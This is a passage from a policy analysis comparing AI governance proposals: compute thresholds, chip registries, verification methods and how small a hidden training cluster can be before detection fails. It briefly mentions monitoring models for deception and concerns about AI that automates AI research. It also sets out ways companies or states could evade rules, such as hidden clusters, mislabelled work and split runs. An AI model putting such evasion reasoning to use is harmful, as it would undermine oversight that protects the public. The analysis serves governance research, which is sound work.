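A year of progress would then take nearly three years, or between two and three and a half years across Larsen's range of estimates. A waiting period would cause a much shorter delay, though the calculation extends a rough estimate to a single company.

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs these accounts, including plans that never mention computing power. For example, a law might require only a safeguard, such as monitoring a model for deception. If a company hasn't installed the safeguard, the government has to stop it from doing something, usually training, until it complies. The company could evade that order by mislabelling work on chips the auditors can see, or by moving the work to chips they can't see. Enforcing the law therefore requires somebody to know how many chips the company has and what it uses them for. Lifland makes an exception for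 an order to switch the chips off, and he has "medium" confidence in the argument overall.

He also argues that delaying training runs achieves little if research continues. Better methods accumulate during the delay, and the next run uses them all at once. In the meantime, a foreign government might steal them. He calculates that Anthropic's six weeks without its main training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. It comes from his own organisation's model, so it depends on the group's assumptions and isn't independent evidence for them.

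### Which rules need the accounts

Amodei's waiting period fits Lifland's argument. Auditors would have to confirm that nobody inside the company was using the new model for research. They would also have to watch the public service, since staff could pose as customers there and bring the results back, or use a competitor's newer model. An evaluator with an employee's access might notice some of this but can't rule out work on an undisclosed cluster. A full account of the chips would help rule that out.

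The argument applies more loosely to limits on training runs. The MIRI draft's rules also depend on knowing where the chips are and how they are being used, but governments and inspectors provide this information, and a company's own accounts would be just another source.

Some measures can slow AI without anyone knowing what the chips are used for. A yearly cap on chip production limits the total supply, and the offline licences in the Compute Pause Button limit how much each chip can compute. Neither requires switching off every chip, but both restrict a hospital's image analysis as much as a laboratory's next model. A government that wants to slow AI research while sparing other uses needs allocation accounts. Incident reports and liability can also work without such accounts, but they fall outside Lifland's claim because they don't directly delay anything.

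Company accounts suit a cap on research much better than a low limit on training runs, because the run limit requires them to be more accurate. If the company in the example hid 1 percent of its computing power, the auditors would miss 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under a 10 percent cap, using them for research would increase the company's research computing by a tenth, which is a modest violation. But the same chips could pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's ban on training runs, in just over a day.

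The boundary between categories is another weakness. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then made chatbots far more useful to customers. A company under a cap would have good reason to describe work like this as safety research, and the auditors would have to judge the work's purpose.

Auditors also can't establish a company's total from its own records, which might omit the hidden chips, so they would need sales records from chipmakers and contracts from cloud providers. Those documents amount to part of a chip registry. A government that started with developers would soon need the hardware rules that Amodei's outline leaves out.

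### What a national law can do about China

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His law would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors could continue, so the lead over China limits how long the slowdown can safely last. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

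On Lifland's figures, the 60-to-90-day wait would use up between two and five months of that lead, and the United States would probably still be ahead. In September, Amodei wrote that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems reliable could greatly reduce the risk, but a delay that long would use up the entire lead unless China also slowed down.

The export controls are meant to help with this by holding China back, and Chinese companies might slow down even without them. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are catching up by distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones. If Anthropic is right, they would have less to copy while American companies waited. This supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that the United States should regulate its own companies first, but nobody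 knows how much Chinese progress depends on copying.

Lifland thinks the time available would still be far too short, because he expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, much longer than the American lead. An international agreement is therefore probably necessary. He would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A. He would resume research only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei is more optimistic, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Someone who expects researchers to solve the main safety problems within a year or two can reasonably prefer his plan, but a treaty is needed if the work is expected to take a decade.

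Export controls could also make a treaty harder to reach. Beijing has already denounced the proposal to add three such measures to the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement and the MIRI draft also restrict exports, but a country can regain access by accepting the rules. Amodei would pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line" on chips, so China would gain less by joining.

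### International lawyers' responses

Four days after Amodei's September essay, Koh, formerly the State Department's chief lawyer, and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to the companies' warnings.

An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a formal treaty. A political commitment, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, needs no vote, so a president can make one quickly, but a successor can abandon it just as quickly. Governments can also pass matching national laws without signing anything, although each then has to trust the others to enforce them. For now, Amodei can cite a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to establish in September. The hotline resembles the early stages of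 the MIRI scenario, before any limits on training.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Like Amodei and Lifland, they focus on the development process. Such audits are easiest where one government has authority over both the company and the auditor. Audits between rival governments raise the same problem of trust as Scholefield and colleagues' treaty.

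### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused the company of running a "regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading companies, for example by imposing costs that newcomers can't afford.

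In September, Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' essays, raised a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, so he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He supports regulation but objects to letting companies write or enforce the rules.

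Amodei's outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. States could pass stricter laws, and following the federal rules wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Government agencies would license the outside testers and could block any company's models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic has already accepted restrictions that no law yet requires, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

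The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on whether it applies to a model that is significantly better than the same company's previous model or to one that is better than any model in the world. The wording leaves this open. In the first case, every frontier company would wait for the same time after each advance, and whoever was ahead would tend to stay ahead. In the second, only the leader would wait, and its rivals could catch up. The charge of regulatory capture is much more plausible if Congress chooses the first version. The costs of testing and resident evaluators would also be hardest to bear for a small company that had just reached the frontier.

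Amodei has a stake in the waiting period he proposes. That doesn't affect whether it would make AI safer, but it is a good reason for someone else to draft the definitions and choose the evaluators.

Congress may soon take up the question. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses from January and that their leaders have backed calls for a bill. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

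## The proposals side by side: coverage, limits and two worked cases

Amodei's outline for Congress would regulate a handful of companies but not their data centres. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would apply to anyone with more than 16 H100s in one place, but would place few requirements on companies as such. The table compares these two and nine other proposals by layer. "None" means the proposal has no separate rule for that layer.

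| Proposal | Chips | Facilities | Training runs | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 | None | Declare large concentrations of hardware | Prohibit above 10^24 FLOP | Show safeguards above 10^21 FLOP; report dangers |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Register; restrict exports (both later) | Cloud firms refuse oversized runs | Prohibit above 10^24 FLOP outside the shared laboratory | Accept audits below the limit (suggested) |
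| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Restrict exports to uncertified states | None | None | Follow national rules that meet an international standard |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Register, as a condition of the facility licence | License above 10^17 FLOP/s; prohibit above 10^19 | License above 10^25 FLOP; prohibit above 10^27 | License applications; prohibit some systems at any size |
| Aguirre, 2025 | License the use of large clusters; restrict exports | None | Register above 10^25 FLOP; prohibit above 10^27 | License by capability; hold liable |
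| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Register; stop smuggling | None, apart from openness between rivals | None | Protect weights and research |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Report sales | Check customers; admit inspectors | Audit above a threshold; pause if unsafe | Accept audits of security and risk management |
| Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Register; license use; cap production | Check customers; admit auditors | Scrutinise or prohibit above 10^25 FLOP | None |
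| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Register; license transfers; cap production (optional) | Declare above 16 H100s; admit inspectors | License above 10^22 FLOP; prohibit above 10^24 | None, but prohibit some research |
| AI 2040, 2026 | Register; license buyers | Declare; run only approved models | License, under a shared ceiling on capability | Publish research |
| Amodei's outline, 2026 | Restrict exports to China | None | Assess risks; government may block | Accept outside tests and resident evaluators; wait before using new models for research |

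The plans with the strictest hardware rules place the lightest duties on developers. The MIRI draft and the Pause Button would track each new chip from the factory onward, but neither would require a company to assess the risks of its own models. *A Narrow Path* is the only plan with separate licences for facilities, training runs and applications, so one product could need three licences.

### A check on the table

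Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sources that describe enforcement in detail, leaving out those that only design institutions or propose a single measure. Four set rules: the MIRI draft, the Pause Button, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. The other four are studies of how to verify an agreement and propose no limits. One of these studies lists up to a hundred policies. Such a catalogue can include a mechanism that nobody proposes to adopt, so a count across all eight sources overstates the support for some measures.

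Of the four plans with rules, only the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. Only *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan would license developers or users, and only the Pause Button and the MIRI draft would cap chip production. These choices make sense together, because officials who can watch the buildings where chips are kept have less need to know who is using them. If the chips stay where they are, officials can use licences to find out whom to watch. Of the eight sources, Aguirre's plan is the only one for which Koopmanschap and Barten list no on-site inspectors, which fits its reliance on chips that report their own use.

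The tables in *How to Catch a GPU* need a few corrections. They list no registry of chip locations for the Pause Button, but Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a central database of each chip's owner, transfers and place of use. Counting that database, all eight sources include such a registry. The tables also list no export controls on AI chips for Aguirre, although in his worked example, members of the agreement restrict sales of high-end hardware to countries outside it. They list kill switches for him but not offline licences, although his renewable permissions have much the same effect.

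### How long the largest cluster needs

The four plans with rules use these limits:

| Plan | Run that needs reporting or approval | Prohibited run | Cluster that needs reporting or approval | Prohibited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | None |
| Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^25 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example | None |
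| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running a model |

Dividing a run limit by a cluster limit gives the time that the largest permitted cluster needs to reach the largest permitted run. At full utilisation, the upper limits give

*A Narrow Path*: 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds ≈ 3.2 years

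Aguirre: 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

If the chips do useful work only half the time, both periods double.

Under *A Narrow Path*, the limits on training runs and clusters support each other because a large run on a permitted cluster would take so long. A company that lied about the size of its run but kept to the cluster limit would have to go undetected for more than three years before it passed 10^27 FLOP.

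Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a finished model. It doesn't restrict the size of a training cluster, although Koopmanschap and Barten put it in the same row as the cluster limit in *A Narrow Path*. The 116 days is therefore not a minimum training time. A company with permission to use 500,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days.

The figure does have a meaning under Aguirre's counting method, because his cap covers all the computation behind an output, including what the model does while producing it. When each output feeds into the next, the total keeps growing. A system running at the speed limit on one long task would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap in 116 days, even if its training had used no computation. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train would reach it in 58 days. The count stops where a person makes a significant change to the input, so the cap also effectively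 limits how long a very fast system can work without human intervention.

Aguirre seems to have matched his numbers deliberately. A cluster running at his reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would also take 116 days to reach his training threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and he notes that the training threshold corresponds to several months of computing at that speed.

The two years that Scher and colleagues calculate is, by contrast, the time a cheat would need to reach the prohibited total on the largest cluster that inspectors don't watch. Under their proposal, owners must declare the chips in any cluster above a set size, but a declared cluster can be as large as the authorities permit. An operator with 100,000 declared H100s could reach the prohibited total in three hours, and only the inspectors would prevent it.

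The same calculation can be made for clusters that escape the other plans' controls. A data centre just too small for a compute licence under *A Narrow Path* would take 317 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's plan, a cluster just too small to need regular permission would take 32 years. Both times are much longer than two years only because these plans set the limit on training runs a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The data centre that would take 317 years to break the rule in *A Narrow Path* could break MIRI's rule in less than four months.

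Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters and 10^25 FLOP for training runs as figures that regulatory proposals often cite. A cluster running at the first figure would reach the second in about 28 hours. A cluster limit that high would do almost nothing to enforce the run limit, so the Pause Button has to rely on controls inside the chips.

### What each plan counts

Two invented cases show what these limits would mean for a developer. In the first, a company trains a new model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents. This takes 29 days at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, under the usual assumption of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. In the second, a small laboratory post-trains an existing model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP on 64 H100s, which takes 37 days.

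The verdicts depend on which computation counts toward the total. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include large searches for good settings, in which a developer trains many trial models. Suppose the company first trains fifty small models at 10^23 FLOP each. The search would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP and break the MIRI limit, although each model is well below it. Aguirre's exception for discarded trial models would exclude the whole search from the total.

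For post-training, Aguirre adds the new computation to the original model's total. The chip receipts that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe would have a similar effect, but a model trained on older chips would have no receipts, so a regulator would have to accept an estimate of its computation.

| Plan | New run, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 20,000 H100s | Post-training, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
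| MIRI draft | Ban | Declaration and monitoring | Ban | Declaration and monitoring |
| Pause Button | Ban or extra scrutiny after 10^25 FLOP | Registered chips with renewable licences | No limit reached, unless the original model was large | Registered chips with renewable licences |
| *A Narrow Path* | Training licence | Ban | No training licence; perhaps an application licence | No licence, or a compute licence if regulators count 8-bit operations |
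| Aguirre | Registration; approval depends on capability | Regular permission from a governor | Depends on the original model | No permission |

### The company with 20,000 chips

The MIRI draft and *A Narrow Path* would both stop this project. The MIRI draft would prohibit the training run, which is 50 times too large, but the company could keep all its chips in a declared facility and use them to run older models. The company could get a licence for the run under *A Narrow Path*, but its cluster is almost twice as fast as permitted.

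The cluster rule is much easier to satisfy. The company could split its hardware into two separate clusters and train on one of them, with about 10,000 chips. The run would then take 58 days instead of 29. The rule's speed limit would therefore delay the project by about a month, whereas being refused a training licence would stop it. The extra month would still give a regulator more time to notice a problem and stop the run. The company would also need a compute licence for the site.

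The run would pass the Pause Button's figure of 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day. If training beyond that figure is prohibited, a sealed module that tracks the whole run would stop the chips at that point. The offline licences are less precise because each counts only one chip's work. An allowance of 5 × 10^20 FLOP per chip would stop 20,000 chips at 10^25 FLOP, but would let 40,000 chips reach twice that. A regulator would therefore need to know the size of the cluster before choosing the allowance.

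Aguirre would interfere least with the run, provided that the model did not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The company would register the run, and its chips would need regular permission to keep working. If the model was going to combine all three properties, a national authority would first have to approve the company's safety plan. The company might also be exempt from strict liability if the run was small enough. Aguirre would set the limit for that exemption at 10^26 FLOP or lower, so the run would qualify if legislators chose 10^26 but not if they chose 10^25. It would also not qualify if the company trained on answers from a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, since that model's computation would count too.

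### The laboratory with 64 chips

The smaller project uses 250 times less computation, and only the MIRI draft would clearly ban it. The draft's post-training limit is 10^23 FLOP, half of what the laboratory wants to use. The 64 chips would also have to be in a declared facility. Dividing them among four sites wouldn't exempt them, because under the draft, chips that work together on one task count as one cluster.

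The post-training limit covers more models in the articles than in the drafters' explanation. Scher and colleagues write that it is meant for models that already existed when the agreement began. Article II, however, defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's initial training, and Article IV bans every such run above 10^23 FLOP. Suppose the laboratory first trained a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with the inspectors' approval. Adding the 2 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training would bring the total to only half the general limit, but a literal reading of the articles would forbid that second run.

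Article II also has no rule for adding up the compute used in several rounds of post-training on one model. The laboratory might claim that its project was twenty runs of 10^22 FLOP, none of them large enough to need approval. Inspectors at the site could treat the series as a single process, but it would be better to settle the point in the definition.

Under *A Narrow Path*, whether the laboratory needs a compute licence depends on the numerical precision at which regulators measure speed. Sixty-four H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^16 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the licensing threshold, and 1.3 × 10^17 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is above it. The laboratory would need an application licence only if it started from a licensed model, and approval would be automatic unless the post-training added significant capability.

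Under Aguirre's proposal, whether the laboratory must report depends mostly on how much compute another developer used to train the original model. If the laboratory started from DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 4.2 × 10^24 and no report would be required. If it started from the company's model in the other case, the total would be 5.02 × 10^25 and it would have to report. The total seems a better guide to danger than the amount of post-training alone, since a little extra training on a very capable model may matter more than a lot on a weak one. But a small laboratory can apply the rule only if the original developer has published a reliable compute figure.

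Offline licences work particularly poorly for these two cases. Each of the laboratory's chips performs 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the project, while each of the company's performs 2.5 × 10^21. A regulator looking only at the use of individual chips would think the laboratory's project was larger.

### Which limits current models exceed

The company's run in the first case is modest by current standards. The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025. Companies often don't publish the figure for their newest models, so any estimate for 2026 is partly a projection. Scher and colleagues cite research by Sevilla and Roldán, who found in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take

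5 × 10^26 FLOP × 4 to 5 = 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

A shortage of chips is unlikely to have prevented this. A run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP takes about 230,000 H100s for 100 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the worldwide number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

The largest models of 2025 exceeded every licensing and reporting threshold in the four plans, as well as the bans at 10^24 FLOP. On this projection, the largest models of 2026 also exceed the 10^27 FLOP ban in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. They would stay below that ban only if training compute grew less than twofold over the year.

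Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit below what companies were already doing, and they cite precedents for this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of them. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The MIRI draft is less strict than these treaties in one respect, because people could keep using models that exceed the limit.

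Setting a threshold that existing models already exceed has harsher consequences under Aguirre's rules. His cap applies to the computation behind every output, so a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would break it each time it answered a question. If governments adopted his original cap of 10^27 FLOP now, companies would have to withdraw their largest models. Aguirre calls this number a starting point and says a larger or smaller one might be justified. The ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have the same effect at 10^24 FLOP.

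### Halt or slow down

The bans at 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP are a factor of a thousand apart. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, it would take a little over six years before runs permitted under the lower limit could produce what takes 10^27 FLOP today.

The drafters chose such different numbers partly because they want to stop different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, since such a system could lead quickly to superintelligence. Aguirre uses his cap mainly against superintelligence itself. He concedes that a limit on computation, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm, and he relies on licences and liability to address that danger. Someone who trusts licences and liability to work can accept a high cap, but it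 would take effect too late in the view of anyone who expects one AGI to build the next within months.

AI 2040 and Amodei's outline contain no fixed limit on training computation. Their supporters want more capable models to arrive, but later and under better supervision, so the proposals call for a limit that rises over time or a temporary delay.

Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they prefer an agreement that can last for decades. Governments could end a long halt early, but might struggle to extend a short one while the problem remained unsolved. They also list the halt's downsides, including the loss of useful AI capabilities and of America's technological lead. Those downsides are certain, while the benefit depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. The two camps disagree much more about that difficulty than about FLOP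 calculations.

### A global body or two governments

Both camps agree that the rules must eventually apply everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The drafters differ over who should make the decisions.

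The MIRI draft and AI 2040 leave them to the United States and China, while Aguirre would set up an international agency.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could set export rules, and that the Chip 4 Alliance of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could help decide which chips to register. The alliance includes many of the countries that make advanced chips, but not China. A body chosen for its control over supply could start work without China's consent, but it would have much more trouble getting inspectors into Chinese data centres.

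The safe starting limit depends partly on which body can change it. Under the MIRI draft, either government can block a lasting cut, so a limit that starts too high may stay too high. An expert panel like the one in the Pause Button could act faster if governments agreed in advance to accept its decisions. Scher and colleagues mention that a real agreement might leave such details out of the main text, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with its inspection arrangements. That would make the limits easier to change but wouldn't by itself remove the veto.

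### Existing chips or only new ones

Al Ramiah and colleagues would register each chip when the factory makes it. The registry would therefore miss chips already sold, although firmware updates could add offline licences, or a first version of Aguirre's controls, to some of them. Scher and colleagues object that an owner could decline to install the update. Inspectors would need to know where the chip was before they could respond.

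How much this matters depends on the run limit. The owner of 1,000 old H100s that the authorities never found could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but would need 32 years to reach 10^27. A plan with the higher limit could still work if the authorities missed a cluster of that size, at least until the limit has to come down. The MIRI draft couldn't, so it includes a search for old chips despite the trouble involved.

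Better technology might eventually make it unnecessary to move the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that controls secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Owners would then have to replace their chips, which might take another four years, or add the controls to the ones they have. Scher and colleagues think adding them could take one to two years, but only if the authorities were already tracking the chips.

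## What can be checked, and how small a hidden cluster can be

Finding old chips is only part of an inspector's job, which Baker and colleagues divide into four questions. Did the operator describe its declared computing accurately? Did that computing follow the rules? Has the operator accounted for everything the chips at known sites did? Are there any undeclared sites?

Suppose a company subject to the MIRI draft has 1,000 H100s at a declared site. In 30 days, with the usual 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, the chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company reports an approved training run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and says the chips spent the remaining time answering customers' questions. Inspectors can repeat samples of the training to check that it happened as reported, and read the code and data to check that it was lawful. But the remaining 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough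 for a prohibited run, so inspectors also need power readings or network records that account for it. They also need a chip registry, because none of these checks would reveal another 1,000 chips in a building the company never mentioned.

The layers of regulation support one another because developers hold the training records, site operators can provide the power and network readings, and chipmakers know whom they sold to. If a treaty puts no duty on one of these groups, at least one of the four questions becomes much harder to answer.

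Good answers to three of the questions don't make up for a bad answer to the fourth. Suppose the checks would catch 90 percent of cheats who lied about a declared run, ran something unlawful or misused a known site, but only 20 percent of those who built a hidden site. A sensible cheat would then build a hidden site, so the system would catch about 20 percent overall. A cheat might also combine small violations, doing part of a run at a known site and part at a hidden one. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check at, for example, half the overall limit.

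Their study covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Many of the checks rely on random samples or approximate measurements, so a small violation can fall within the margin of error. Looking for smaller clusters would also intrude on more businesses and eventually on consumer hardware. So their conclusion that states could eventually verify an agreement doesn't extend to a limit of 16 chips.

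### Which checks are ready

Drafters have drawn on two catalogues of verification methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose cooperation they need. A government can use satellite images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without the other side's permission. It needs permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Having chips report their location or use would require help from chipmakers.

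Scher and Thiergart (2024) compiled a much longer catalogue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft. They warn that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, but think physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away to make sure declared chips aren't moved.

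It is less clear whether inspectors could also check what the chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. The paper deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that training methods improve quickly, and that the rules cover even secret military uses of AI.

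The work would need two main investments. States would have to install verification devices in data centres, such as network equipment that hashes all the data passing through it. They would also have to build a data centre that both sides inspect and guard. The operator would submit its real code and data there, and its computers would check them against the hashes, test whether the operator's work was lawful and release only the result. This resembles the small trusted cluster that Shavit proposed in 2023, but at the scale of an international agreement.

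Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy separate devices like these in as little as several months of focused work, though the cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are uncertain. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

That delay matters most for the Pause Button and Aguirre's plan, which rely on chips to enforce the rules. Existing security features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

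Researchers also disagree about how far to trust evidence from people. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, though they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is less suitable as an independent foundation for an agreement. The disagreement matters most for small clusters, because a few people can run them.

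### Monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. The first covers Baker and colleagues' first three questions. The other two split the question about undeclared sites into one about new chips and one about chips already in use.

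Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could solve the first two problems now, if necessary by crude means. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored data centre, and governments can halt production at the few factories able to make advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues set a higher standard, asking whether a data centre can prove its compliance while it keeps running. Cutting the power would stop a violation, but also the lawful uses that most of the proposals are meant to protect.

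If governments track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so they need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement begins. The first two problems get only moderately harder as the limits fall, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Enforcement costs more when more people own enough chips to break the rules, but the methods still work. Lower limits do more to hinder the search for hidden chips, because a small site leaves less evidence than a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this part of enforcement to fail first.

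### How many chips can outsiders trace?

The best public evidence on where the chips are comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts computing power in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip can count as more than one. Tracing most of this computing power was possible because a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

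Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belongs to smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million is about two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre, so nobody could plausibly hide all of it in one place.

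Inspectors can't tell from an owner's name where a chip is or who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which are presumably still counted under other owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the chips, but that figure is now out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 percent, across 86 sites. By 3 December it had risen to 46 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

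The increase suggests that the earlier figure reflected how much Epoch AI had searched more than how much could be found. Most of the chips it hasn't located are probably not hidden. Its database covers mainly American sites, and Epoch AI says it may be missing many data centres below 100 megawatts, each of which could hold tens of thousands of H100s. A government with sales records and the power to demand answers should be able to locate a much larger share of the chips on its own territory.

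### Why detection gets harder below 10,000 chips

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of this size, mainly from satellite images, if nobody is trying to hide them. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of hospitals and supermarkets. With 100, nothing visible from outside distinguishes the site, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

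The main test of this used a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16, so the test shows that small sites are harder to find, but not how much harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and more effort might reveal smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

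*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, so suspicious sites would have to be visited. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is about the power used by a site with 100 H100s. The 20 challenge inspections a year in the MIRI draft might be enough to investigate a few large sites, but not thousands of sites.

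A site with 5,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart think is too little to reveal the site. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

### What this means for each plan's limits

The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the plans' limits on training runs, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. Detection becomes difficult at around the first size, and the second is well below that.

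| Prohibited run | 10,000 hidden H100s | 1,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (Pause Button, on the strict reading) | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10^27 FLOP (*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre) | 3.2 years | 32 years |

Satellites therefore help enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, since anyone breaking it within a year would need a site large enough to notice, but they help very little with a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

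The sites that outsiders can mostly find are 625 times the size of the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips. Enforcing that limit depends on owners obeying domestic law, on sales records and on informants. Even if records let the authorities trace 99 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1 percent could form more than 12,000 clusters of 16.

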